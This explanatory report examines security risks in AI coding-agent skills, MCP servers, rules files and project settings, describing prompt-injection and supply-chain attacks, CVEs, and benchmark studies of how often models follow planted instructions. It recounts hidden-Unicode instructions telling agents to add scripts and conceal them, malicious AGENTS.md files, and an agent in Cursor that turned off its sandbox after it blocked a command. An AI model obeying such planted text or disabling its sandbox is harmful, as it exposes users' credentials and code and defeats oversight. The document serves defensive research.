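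Reviewers can at least check who controls what a skill relies on. In an April 2026 audit shown on skills.sh's *stitch* (2026), the company Socket warned that a different Stitch skill told agents to run an npm package that didn't match the official one. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) reports that ClawHub's scanner rated another skill suspicious the same month, partly because the listing didn't declare the packages and access key that the skill's instructions required. A similar check might have exposed stitch-design.ai, which was not a Google address. But a scanner can record a relevant fact and still give it little weight. Skillstore's catalogue page *brand-landingpage* rates AIR's skill "Low Risk" while noting that it uses the network and runs external commands.

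A narrower rule would let an agent read an outside page for information but not install or run anything on that page's instructions unless the user agrees. The agent's software would have to enforce this, because AIR's skill told the model not to trouble the user with installation, and a model that followed it would have had no reason to ask.

Publishers could also bundle all the text an agent needs into the skill's folder. A hash or signature then covers all of that text, and any change to it requires a new release that scanners can examine. But bundled text goes out of date sooner, and the publisher has to update it. The same protection also has to cover anything the text tells the agent to fetch. Karli's setup guide was inside the skill folder, but it told the agent to download code from a server that could send something different each time. A safe guide would name an exact package version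 and its hash.

Where bundling is impractical, a skill could store the hash of each linked page as the reviewer saw it, and the client could refuse a page that no longer matches. This works well for a script or a file at a fixed commit. But on an ordinary web page, a new date or menu item changes the hash even when the instructions are the same, so users would soon get used to overriding the warning.

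### Scanning again

ClawHub's daily VirusTotal scans can catch a skill whose files have changed, or one whose malware has become known since the previous scan. They would have had a fair chance of detecting the Paperclip setup guide, which contained an undisguised command to download and run code. For skills.sh, Socket's audit page gives the date and the commit examined. A 5 July audit of the Paperclip skills would have been correct for that commit but useless after 11 July. The site could compare the audited commit with the current one and withdraw the "Pass" whenever they differ.

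To detect changes to a linked page, a scanner has to open the link and read the page on every scan. Some scanners report whether a skill fetches anything. For instance, the audit of skills.sh's *stickify* (2026) records that the scanner found no remote fetches in the skill, which contains only text. Such skills need a new scan only when their files change, which would leave more time for scanning skills that do fetch content.

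An attacker can still show the scanner a different page. The redirects that Manifold found were cloaked, so some visitors got a harmless result, and the firm observed the scams on macOS. A scanner that visits from a Linux server in a data centre might never receive the page that a user's agent receives. Even frequent scans leave gaps, and an attacker needs to keep the malicious page up only while the intended victims are working.

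### Asking for approval again

When a user approves an MCP server, the client can store a hash of each tool's name, description and input schema. If any of them changes, the client turns that tool off, shows the old and new wording side by side, and waits for the user to decide. In the email example, the user would see one added sentence about a blind copy, which is much easier to judge than a complete list of tools.

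Operators also change tool descriptions for good reasons, and people who see a prompt every week will start approving changes without reading them. Clients could accept the removal of a tool silently and ask only about new tools and altered text. An agent that works overnight with nobody available to approve a change would have to continue without the changed tool. Approval prompts don't help if the operator leaves the description alone and changes what the tool does, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did in its code, or puts new instructions into the tool's results.

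Few clients had adopted such measures by late 2026, and the most common ones deal with new versions:

| Software | What it does about later changes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | Waits two hours before an automatic extension update | Updates from exempt publishers; linked pages |
| Dependabot | Waits three days before proposing an update that fixes no known flaw | Malware that stays hidden longer |
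| pnpm 10.16 and later | Refuses versions younger than a limit that the project sets | Everything, if an older pnpm runs the installation |
| Azure's Plugin Marketplace | Pins each installation to a commit, with manual updates by default | Linked pages |
| ClawHub | Scans listed skills again every day | Changes to linked pages that the scan does not open |

Users often have to add their own check for changes to tool descriptions. Snyk's Agent Scan grew out of mcp-scan, a separate program that introduced hashing of tool descriptions to report when they changed. Microsoft's documentation for Visual Studio Code describes a trust prompt when a user adds an MCP server or edits its configuration, but a remote operator can rewrite a description without touching that configuration. Microsoft's stricter 2025 plan for MCP on Windows barred servers from changing their tool definitions while running.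 A server would therefore have to restart to change its tools, and the client could then compare the new descriptions with the approved ones.

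## Instructions and settings that arrive with a project

An extension from a marketplace can be stopped at several points, such as the publisher's login, the marketplace's review and the user's decision to install it, but files in a code repository don't go through any of these checks. When developers clone a repository (download a copy of it), they also get any rules files, hooks and MCP server definitions inside. An agent may act on these as soon as someone opens the folder.

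### How a project configures an agent

Teams put these files in repositories so that everyone has the same set-up. One person writes down the coding conventions or connects the agent to a test database, and everyone else gets the change the next time they update their copy.

| File in the project | Software that reads it | What it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Codex and many other agents | Standing instructions |
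| CLAUDE.md | Claude Code | Standing instructions |
| .claude/settings.json | Claude Code | Hooks, environment variables and approvals for MCP servers |
| .mcp.json | Claude Code | MCP server definitions |
| .amazonq/mcp.json | Amazon Q | MCP server definitions |
| .vscode/tasks.json | Visual Studio Code | Commands that can run when the folder opens |

Some agents read instruction files written for other agents. According to Snowflake's *Instruction files*, the company's CoCo Desktop agent loads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, among others, at the start of every conversation.

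A local MCP server is a program, so its definition has to include the command that starts it:

```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "test-runner": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["tools/runner.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

The name, test-runner, is only a label. The agent's software runs whatever command follows it, whether or not that command starts a server. Anyone who can change this file can therefore choose a command to run on every collaborator's machine. Hooks and editor tasks carry the same risk.

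Attackers already use such files. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a tasks.json file, from a folder called "coding-challenge", that was set up to download code from GitHub and run it in memory when someone opened the folder. The code resembled campaigns, often attributed to North Korea, that pose as technical tests for IT professionals. Somebody submitted the file to VirusTotal on 19 March 2026, and for several days no security engine there flagged it.

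### The Amazon Q flaw of 2026

The intruder behind the 2025 Amazon Q compromise had to get malicious text into an official release. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes a later flaw, CVE-2026-12957, that let an attacker reach users of a genuine release through an ordinary repository:

1. The attacker puts a file called .amazonq/mcp.json in a repository. It defines an MCP server whose start command is really a shell command of the attacker's choosing.
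2. A developer clones the repository and opens the folder in Visual Studio Code.
3. When the developer activates Amazon Q, the extension reads the file and starts the "server" without asking.
4. The new process inherits the developer's environment variables, which are named values that programs pass to the programs they start. For someone working with cloud services, these often include AWS keys and other access tokens.
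5. The command runs with those credentials and sends its results to the attacker.

In Wiz's test, the command looked up which AWS account the developer was logged in to and sent the result to an outside server. The result identified the account but did not include the developer's AWS keys. A different command could have sent the keys, because the process had access to them.

Wiz and AWS disagree about what the user had to do for the attack to work. Wiz reports that no dialog appeared and that no trust check stopped the command in an untrusted folder. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the attack works only if the user trusts the workspace when prompted. The disagreement affects how serious the flaw looks, but in both accounts the user never saw or approved the command itself.

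Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, and Amazon fixed it on 12 May in version 1.65.0 of the language server, the background program behind the extension. Amazon Q now asks the user before loading a server that a project defines. AWS advises customers to install version 1.69.0, which also fixes a flaw involving links to files outside the trusted folder. According to The Hacker News (2026), nobody is known to have exploited CVE-2026-12957.

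Wiz also recommends giving each new process only the environment variables it needs. This would limit the damage when a user approves a malicious server by mistake.

### Claude Code settings that took effect too early

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security firm Check Point report three flaws they found in Claude Code. An attacker could exploit all three through the project's own settings file.

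The first involved hooks. When the researchers opened a test project, Claude Code showed a prompt to confirm that they trusted the folder, with a notice that it might execute files "with your permission". They accepted, expecting another prompt before anything ran, but a hook in the project immediately opened the calculator. Anthropic fixed this by making the warning clearer.

The new warning also covered MCP servers, so the researchers looked for a way around it. They found two settings that a project could include to have its own servers approved automatically. With these settings in place, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before the user could answer it. This flaw is tracked as CVE-2025-59536.

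CVE-2026-21852 exposed the user's API key, the credential that Claude Code sends with each request to Anthropic. A project could change the setting that determines where those requests go, ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, to an attacker's server. Claude Code then sent its first requests, including the key, before the user had answered the trust prompt.

| Flaw | Reported to Anthropic | Fixed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
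| Project hooks | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Clearer warning |
| CVE-2025-59536 | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | No MCP server starts before the user approves |
| CVE-2026-21852 | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | No request goes out before the user accepts the trust prompt |

ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) rates the severity of the first two flaws at 8.7 out of 10 and the key theft at 5.3. The lower score may understate the harm to a team. Donenfeld and Vanunu used a key to reach files that colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. The service blocked downloads of uploaded files, so they asked Claude to make an identical copy of one and downloaded the copy.

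The fixes ensure that the user's answer comes first, but a project can still supply the settings, so someone who trusts a malicious project can still be attacked through them. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two settings files that redirected Claude Code to little-known third-party services. It isn't clear that either service was stealing data, but both could have read the prompts and source code that passed through them.

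### What an approval should be attached to

A prompt that appears in time can still fail if the software stores the user's answer in the wrong way. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found this problem in Cursor, which prompted the user once about each new MCP server and then tied the approval to the server's name.

An attacker with write access to a shared repository could add a server with a harmless command, such as one that prints a word. Once a colleague had approved it, the attacker could replace the command and keep the server's name. Cursor then ran the new command without asking, and did so every time the colleague opened the project. In the researchers' test, the command gave them remote control of the machine.

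Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Any change to the definition, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt. An approval tied to a hash behaves the same way, because it no longer applies once the text changes.

A hash of the definition still doesn't cover everything that runs. In the test-runner example, the definition specifies only that Python should run tools/runner.py, so an attacker could rewrite that script without changing the definition. The next table shows when the user would get a new prompt, depending on what the software attached the approval to.

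| Approval attached to | An added space | A new command | A rewritten runner.py |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project folder | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| The server's name | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| A hash of the definition's text | Prompt | Prompt | No prompt |
| A hash of the command and its arguments | No prompt | Prompt | No prompt |
| A hash of the command, its arguments and the script | No prompt | Prompt | Prompt |

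The last option gives the best protection with the fewest pointless questions. It takes more work to build because the software has to find the other local files the script uses. If the command downloads a package, the definition also has to pin it.

Developers edit their own scripts so often that a prompt after every edit would be too disruptive. The software could skip the prompt for changes the user made on that machine and show it only for changes that arrive from other people. Rules files could be handled the same way.

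### Hidden characters in rules files

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes characters that are invisible on screen, such as those that control the direction of text or join neighbouring letters. A language model still receives them with the rest of the file.

Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, used such characters to hide instructions in a rules file. The visible part looked like ordinary advice on writing web pages. In the hidden part, Karliner told the agent to add a script from an attacker's website, presented this as a security requirement and said not to mention it. When Karliner asked Cursor for a simple page, the agent included the script and did not mention it in its reply. The method also worked on GitHub Copilot.

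Karliner's article includes a harmless example in its reference list, where invisible characters spell out an instruction for any model reading the page to print 20 evil emoji and add a joke about getting hacked.

The hidden text didn't show up in GitHub's pull requests either, so a reviewer could approve the file without seeing the instructions. Copies of the repository often keep them too. Cursor and GitHub replied in March 2025 that users were responsible for what they accepted, but on 1 May GitHub started warning about files with hidden Unicode text. GitHub (2025) advises opening such a file in an editor that shows the characters, as Visual Studio Code does by default.

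Hiding instructions with invisible characters is one of the easier attacks to detect, because software can search for the characters without understanding the instructions. Some of these characters have legitimate uses in emoji and in languages such as Arabic, so banning them all would cause problems, but an English rules file rarely needs them. Searching for them has limited benefit because attackers rarely hide text this way, according to VirusTotal's October figures.

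### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 the firm Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md file, written in plain, visible text, on a customer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the file was meant to make OpenAI's Codex install function-color, a malicious npm package. Forever's software blocked the installation.

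Nobody knew how the file got into the Downloads folder. *Forever* showed that a website could have put it there, since browsers can save a file to that folder without a click. Operating systems require confirmation before running a downloaded program, but not for a text file, since it isn't a program.

Codex follows an AGENTS.md only if it trusts the folder, and it treats Downloads as trusted once the user has worked there. When the researchers started Codex in Downloads and gave it any task, it first added the attacker's server to its settings and then installed the package. This happened in over 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the malware. The settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects also loaded the server. Codex refused a short request to install the package, but the AGENTS.md that worked was 13 KB long and read like a dull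 engineering guide.

Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file with instructions for the agent to save a settings change that looked like a company's internal gateway. The attack worked about half the time, and when it did, the user's login token was sent to the researchers' server. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, the file used ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, the setting behind CVE-2026-21852. Anthropic had stopped projects from using that setting before the user agreed, but in this attack the agent wrote it itself.

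About half of Forever's customers run an agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes. Clubic reports that Claude Code was started there more than 1,300 times. These figures come from one firm's customers and don't show how many people have received a malicious file.

Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. That seems too generous to the vendors, since Amazon treated a similar problem in its Kiro editor as a vulnerability and fixed it in version 0.11. Crafted instructions could make Kiro's agent write to files such as tasks.json, whose commands would run the next time someone opened the folder (GCVE, 2026). Other agents could refuse to change their own settings in response to a rules file, or ignore rules files in the Downloads folder.

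The risk is greater when nobody is supervising the agent. Waizman (2026) found in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* that Codex's non-interactive mode, meant for unattended work, carried out malicious instructions in a project's AGENTS.md before starting on the user's request.

### Package malware that edits agents' settings

In 2026, several malicious packages stole credentials and then added their own entries to agents' settings, which let the attackers run their code again later.

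The first of these campaigns, SANDWORM_MODE, used at least 19 npm packages, many with misspelled names such as claud-code. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) reports that the packages added a malicious MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants. The server offered three harmless-looking tools, each with hidden instructions to read SSH keys and cloud credentials. On developers' machines, the malware waited 48 to 96 hours before this stage (Help Net Security, *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack*, 2026), so a short sandbox test would have missed it.

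The TanStack attack in May, which led to the malicious Nx Console release, used hooks. Tenable explains that the malware searched the user's home folder for agents' settings files and added a command that ran at the start of every session. Removing the TanStack package would not have removed that command.

In June a related worm called Miasma targeted source repositories directly. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examines one commit, titled as a routine dependency update, that added six files. One was a 4.3 MB program that stole credentials. The other five each contained the same short command to start it, triggered through Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and the project's test command.

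GitHub disabled 73 repositories belonging to Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*. Microsoft restored them after a review and notified a small number of customers. Smaller projects took longer to recover. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that the worm was still in 123 repositories on 11 June, eight days after the attack.

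In July, malware from the same family appeared in npm packages from AsyncAPI, a project that maintains a standard for describing message-based software. @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026) reports that the malware rewrote settings for Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini and Visual Studio Code so that opening an affected repository would run it again. As in the TanStack attack, the packages had valid provenance attestations.

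A package can also leave instructions for an agent instead of a command. In a demonstration by NVIDIA, a malicious library checked whether Codex was running it and, if so, wrote a new AGENTS.md file. Its instructions were to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and not mention the change.

### Trust prompts and habit

Visual Studio Code's Workspace Trust feature asks whether the user trusts a folder and restricts what can run there until the user agrees. Other tools have similar prompts. These prompts give developers a chance to inspect an unfamiliar project, but a single answer covers everything in the folder, often including files added later.

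Vendors rely heavily on that answer. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes another attack reported by Forever Security, in which an HTML file in a project could read files anywhere on the disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the user had already trusted the folder, though Anthropic accepted another firm's report filed a day later. The vendors' argument is reasonable, because a trusted project can usually run a build script that reads the same files. But a user who clicks "Trust" so that an agent can start work may not realise how much they are allowing.

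Gal Weizman of Forever told Help Net Security that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". SafeDep also describes developers clicking through trust prompts without reading them. Neither observation is a measured rate, but developers have a clear incentive to accept, because nearly every project they open is harmless and the agent can't do the work if they refuse.

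Narrower prompts have the same weakness if they appear too often. In Forever's test of Cursor, a web page hid a command behind a "Start setup" button. The agent asked to run the command, and one press of Enter approved it. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again.

With a better design, users would lose less by refusing. The agent could read and edit an unfamiliar project straight away, with the project's hooks, MCP servers and environment settings turned off. It would ask permission only when the user needed one of them, and show the exact command. Most projects would then cause no prompts, so people would be more likely to read the few that appeared.

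### How the other defences compare

Ignoring project settings by default would have stopped the Amazon Q attack and all three Claude Code attacks, whatever the user clicked. But teams would lose their shared set-up until each member turned it on. Rules files are harder to leave out, because an agent that ignores the project's conventions does worse work. One compromise is to load them without treating them as authorisation for new software or changes to settings.

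Code-owner review requires named people to approve any change to certain files before it reaches the main branch. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend that organisations define which agent files a repository may contain and review changes to them before merging. A reviewer could easily have noticed the changed command in the Cursor attack, or a "dependency update" that touched five tools' settings and no dependencies. The requirement has to apply to every commit, or an attacker with a stolen token can push directly to the branch. Code-owner review doesn't protect someone who clones an attacker's own repository.

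Reviewers may miss malicious prose even when it is visible. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports a study in which 15 people each checked three project guides for anything unusual. None identified the malicious steps, which looked like normal setup instructions, and in 40% of the reviews they commented only on grammar or wording. Agents followed such steps in up to 85% of cases. The group was small, and people with a specific checklist might do better. A code owner could check whether each new line sends data, installs something or changes a setting.

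| Attack | Trust prompt | Project settings off by default | Code-owner review | Showing hidden characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server in a stranger's repository | Only if the user refuses | Yes | No | No |
| Approved server whose command changes | No | Only if the opt-in is tied to a hash | Yes, if the reviewer reads the change | No |
| Hidden text in a team's rules file | No, the team trusts the project | Only if it covers rules files | Only if the characters are visible | Yes |
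| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Not if the user has worked there before | Only if it covers rules files | No | No |
| Miasma commit to a trusted project | No | Yes for the agents' hooks, no for the test command | Yes, if every commit needs approval | No |
| Malware that edits settings in the home folder | No | No | No | No |

The last attack gets past all four defences because the malware changes the user's personal settings, which the agent trusts in every project. The agent could store a hash of each approved hook and server and ask about new ones, but malware with the user's permissions could also change the hashes. A company can prevent this by keeping the approved list in a file that only an administrator can edit. On a personal computer, the best chance is to block the malicious package before it runs, which a cooldown can do if someone discovers the malware in time.

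## What approving a text leaves open: the model, the context and the permissions

Even if an administrator reviews every skill, hook and server on a developer's machine and locks the approved list, the same files might lead to different actions a month later. For example, an approved skill for tidying projects might contain the line "remove files that are no longer needed". Given this same instruction, one model might delete two temporary files, another might ask first, and a third might delete old test data that somebody still uses.

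### Why an approval can expire

The argument has four steps:

1. Reviewing an object predicts what will happen only if the object largely determines its own behaviour.
2. What an agent does with an instruction also depends on the model that reads it, the other text in the context, and the tools and permissions available.
3. All of these can change while the package stays the same.
4. An approval of the text alone can therefore go out of date without any change that a hash or signature would detect.

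In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang and colleagues at Tencent argue that some weaknesses of deployed agents appear only while the agent is running, and that reading the source code won't generally reveal them.

Routine product updates can change when an approved skill runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code from version 2.1.286 can, under certain conditions, tell the model to run an installed skill named "verify" right before each commit. A skill that someone approved for occasional use could then start running many times a day.

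Ordinary code also depends on its environment, and reviewing it is still worthwhile. A script may call a library that changes next week or read a settings file that somebody edits. The difference between code and agent instructions is partly one of degree. Developers can usually list what a program depends on, fix the library versions and ship everything together. A model reads its whole context at once, so any sentence there may affect how it follows another.

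A programming language has a specification, so if two interpreters treat the same valid line differently, one of them usually has a bug. No specification defines what a model must do when it reads "remove files that are no longer needed", so if a new model deletes more than the old one, a developer has no rule to cite in a bug report.

A company can keep a model's weights and settings unchanged for years if the weights are downloadable and it runs the model on its own machines. Users of a hosted model depend on the provider to keep offering the version they tested. Even when the model stays the same, the user's request, the other skills and any web pages in the context can still vary.

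The argument also doesn't show that most approvals expire. A skill that lists a journal's citation rules will probably be harmless with any model, and text that a reviewer rejects as malicious stays malicious. Experiments are needed to measure how much the model and context matter.

### Skill-Inject: the same instructions in 11 models

In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) put harmful instructions into 23 otherwise legitimate skills. Thirty were instructions that no agent should ever follow, such as deleting all the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. Another 41 were harmful only in some settings. One of these, a backup step like the one in the malicious PowerPoint skill, is acceptable only if the user's company owns the backup server.

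The researchers ran the skills in the coding agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To test the context-dependent instructions, they gave the agent standing instructions that contained no policy on the action, a company policy that forbade it, or one that authorised it. They then used a separate model to determine from the output, the files and the record of shell commands whether the agent had carried out the instruction.

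The table gives the share of instructions that the agent carried out, for seven of the 11 models.

| Model | Always harmful | Context-dependent, no policy | Policy forbids it | Policy authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
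| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |

The rate for always-harmful instructions varied about sevenfold between models. Haiku's figures are low partly because it is a weaker model. Without a policy, it completed only 64.8% of the users' own tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus.

Context also mattered, but not always as intended. Authorising the action made Opus far less likely to perform it. In one run, Opus treated the genuine policy authorising the action as part of an attack because the policy mentioned the same address as the skill. If a company owned the backup server, its approved skill might stop working after the company wrote a policy allowing backups.

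Moving the harmful step from SKILL.md into a script raised the share of context-dependent attacks that agents carried out from 53.8% to 71.8%. Agents often ran the script without reading it.

Language models also differed as reviewers, so an automated approval depends on which model gave it. When asked whether they would recommend each skill, seven models approved between 88.2% and 98.5% of the clean ones. Opus 4.5 also approved 4.4% of the skills with harmful instructions, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini approved 35.3%. When a policy authorised the added step, Opus 4.5 approved none of the skills and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini approved 67.6%.

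A later study, *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026), used 48 of these injections to test a guardian, a second agent that runs on the same model and watches for attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a static guardian let through 7.2% of attacks and a dynamic one 12.9%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the dynamic guardian did better, letting through 2.9% compared with 5.0% for the static one.

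### The August 2026 risk assessment

For *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues worked with Transurban, a toll-road company considering coding agents for its engineers. They took 471 Linux attack commands from a public security-testing library. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, which produced 2,826 malicious skills. Each skill presented its command as a mandatory check to run before any other work.

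The researchers then asked two agents to build a simple web app in a folder containing one of the skills. Both agents could act without human approval and had 120 seconds per run. Across 5,629 completed runs, the attack succeeded in about 96% of those with Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of those with Qwen Code. Which model had written the description made little difference.

These figures count a run as a success for the attacker if the agent committed to running the command, even if the command never ran. The researchers confirmed that a command had run in only one case, and they attribute this mainly to the time limit and the restrictive test environment. The figures are good evidence of how readily the agents accepted the instruction, but they don't measure damage.

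Even the intentions were hard to classify. Three language models judged each transcript, and their rates for Qwen Code were 94.8%, 72.3% and 22.4%. A human check of the disputed runs led to an estimate of 70.9%, close to the majority-vote result.

In one case, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code received the same skill, which contained a command that would plant code to read a system file. Gemini CLI announced that it would run the command as the project guidelines required. Qwen Code read the script, called it a security concern and did not run it. Agents recognized the danger in only 1.99% of all runs. In most of the other failed attacks, the agent either never mentioned the command or mentioned it without running it. Qwen Code also skipped the command 74 times because it seemed irrelevant to a web app, so it might have run the command if the user had requested something else.

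Gemini CLI ran Gemini 3 Flash, the model that carried out 62.2% of the always-harmful instructions in Skill-Inject. The assessment's higher figure probably reflects its "mandatory" wording and looser definition of success, and neither number is a fixed property of the model. The assessment recommends scanning skills before an agent loads them and requiring human approval for risky actions, but it tested no defences.

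### Harmless skills that become harmful together

Both studies began with malicious text. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether skills that look safe separately can cause harm together. In 150 cases, one skill could only find items, such as devices or accounts, and another could change them. The agent worked in a simulated environment, and a case counted as harmful only if the agent changed the same item the search had found.

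This never happened with the search skill alone, and with the other skill alone the average rate across nine models was 1.4%. With both installed and a neutrally worded request, the average was 33.6%, with individual models ranging from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

A second experiment added a skill that reviewed other skills and endorsed a harmful one. Across five models, the average rate of harmful installations rose from 1.1% to 83.9%. This is weaker evidence that individually harmless skills can cause harm in combination, because a competent review of the skill being installed could have caught the problem. But it does show that an agent may rely heavily on another skill's approval.

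In a third experiment, agents decided whether to approve risky requests in areas such as finance and privacy. On average, they approved 15.7% of requests when the surrounding text was unrelated to the decision, 27.0% when it was related, and 34.0% when an advisory skill had supplied a favourable but non-binding assessment. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell slightly instead, so extra context can also make a model more careful.

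In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous combinations among 1,587 skills from 75 of GitHub's most popular repositories and confirmed two. One combined a skill that searches past Claude Code conversations with another developer's skill that posts to Slack. An attacker could hide an instruction in a GitHub issue that the agent reads. The search skill could retrieve that instruction weeks later, and the agent could then send private data through Slack. In tests with shell commands approved in advance, GPT-5.2-Codex sent an unauthorised message in two of 12 runs, and GLM-5 followed the instruction in seven of 12.

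A collection of 1,587 skills contains about 1.26 million pairs, so the scanner's two findings suggest that such combinations are rare among popular skills, although it may have missed some. Checking every pair in advance would be hard for a marketplace, since ClawHub's 68,096 skills in July 2026 made about 2.3 billion pairs. A user with 20 skills has only 190 pairs, so it makes more sense to check combinations on the user's machine whenever they add a skill.

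### What happens when the model changes

Several of these experiments tested successive versions of a model on the same skills, so the versions can be compared. *SkillHarm* (2026) also ran one set of malicious skills on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Schmotz and colleagues, context-dependent instructions, no policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 37.4% | Gemini 3 Flash: 67.6% |
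| *SkillHarm*, manipulating the agent's output | GPT-5.4: 53.8% | GPT-5.5: 23.1% |
| *SkillHarm*, installing a backdoor | GPT-5.4: 66.7% | GPT-5.5: 77.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, a search skill and an action skill together | GPT-5.4: 4.4% | GPT-5.5: 48.1% |
| Xie and colleagues, installing an endorsed harmful skill | Claude Opus 4.5: 100% | Claude Opus 4.6: 25.2% |

Upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would have made one kind of attack less likely to work but a combination of skills about ten times as likely to cause harm. The two *SkillHarm* categories contain few cases, and the rise for backdoors appears to be only two cases. The other changes are harder to dismiss because they are larger. The newer Gemini model also completed more of the users' tasks, so greater ability may explain part of its result.

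Newer models have generally become better at resisting ordinary prompt injection. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. For OpenAI's models, it barely changed, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for the best GPT-5.6 variant. Resistance can also decline from one model to the next. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's own robustness score for one type of injection fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5.

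Willison (2026) describes a test in which about 6,000 attempts failed to get secrets out of an email agent running Opus 4.6. Willison credits the labs' training for this but still advises against systems in which one successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage. The same caution applies to skills, perhaps more strongly, because the model is supposed to follow their instructions.

All these models now have successors, so the percentages are dated. The tests also mostly cover malicious or risky skills, and there is much less evidence on how ordinary, benign skills behave from one model version to the next.

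### Engineering practices without a close counterpart

Software teams have several ways to check that a program still does what they approved, and most of them rely on code having a fixed meaning.

A reproducible build lets two people compile the same source separately and get identical files, so either can detect tampering in the build. A skill passes this test easily because its source and its released form are usually the same text. It would be more useful to reproduce the agent's behaviour, but that varies even when the inputs are identical. Setting a model's temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness, but Yang, Fu and colleagues point out that differences in hardware and in how a provider groups requests can still change the output. The nearest substitute for reproducing the behaviour is to run the same task many times and publish the rate of each outcome.

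Type checking rejects a program that passes a name where a function expects a number. A tool's input schema similarly restricts the values an agent sends to an MCP server. The body of a SKILL.md has no types, and a checker can't reject "tidy the report" as too vague. Gandhi and colleagues built a check that compares the abilities a skill declares with what its scripts do, such as using the network. It reported no mismatches in 1,587 skills, but it can't examine a skill that declares nothing.

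Dependency graphs show which components rely on each other. Gandhi and colleagues draw a similar graph for skills, linking two skills when one writes a file or setting that the other reads. The conversation search and the Slack skill shared no file or setting, so the graph had no link between them until a language model suggested one. On a benchmark of 1,325 skill sets adapted from Xie and colleagues, the completed scanner found 99.6% of the risky sets, and 98.7% of its alarms were correct. The links in such a graph are partly predictions about what an agent might do, unlike a program's imports, which are listed in its code.

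Regression tests are the easiest practice to adapt. A developer reruns a set of old tests after every change to make sure that nothing has broken. For a skill, the model and the agent software have to count as changes too. A useful record of a test run would contain:

- the hash of the skill folder
- the exact model, its settings and the version of the agent
- the permissions and the other extensions installed
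- the requests tested and the number of runs for each
- the files opened, commands run and addresses contacted

The record should include the model's settings, because they can matter as much as the choice of model. In Cisco's comparison of 15 models, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages was 44.83 points lower for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning mode on than with it off.

A few clean runs are weak evidence that a skill is safe. If a skill causes no harm in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harm is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 14% after 20 runs and 1% after 300. At two and a half minutes per run, the time SkillDetonate needed, 300 runs on each of three models would take one machine about 38 hours. A large publisher could do this for its main skills, but few volunteers could. The result would also apply only to the requests tested.

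### Declared permissions and the allowed-tools field

Permissions limit what an agent can do regardless of how the model interprets a sentence. A phone app declares that it uses the camera, and the operating system blocks access if the user refuses. A browser similarly limits which websites an extension can read. Microsoft planned declared privileges for MCP servers on Windows.

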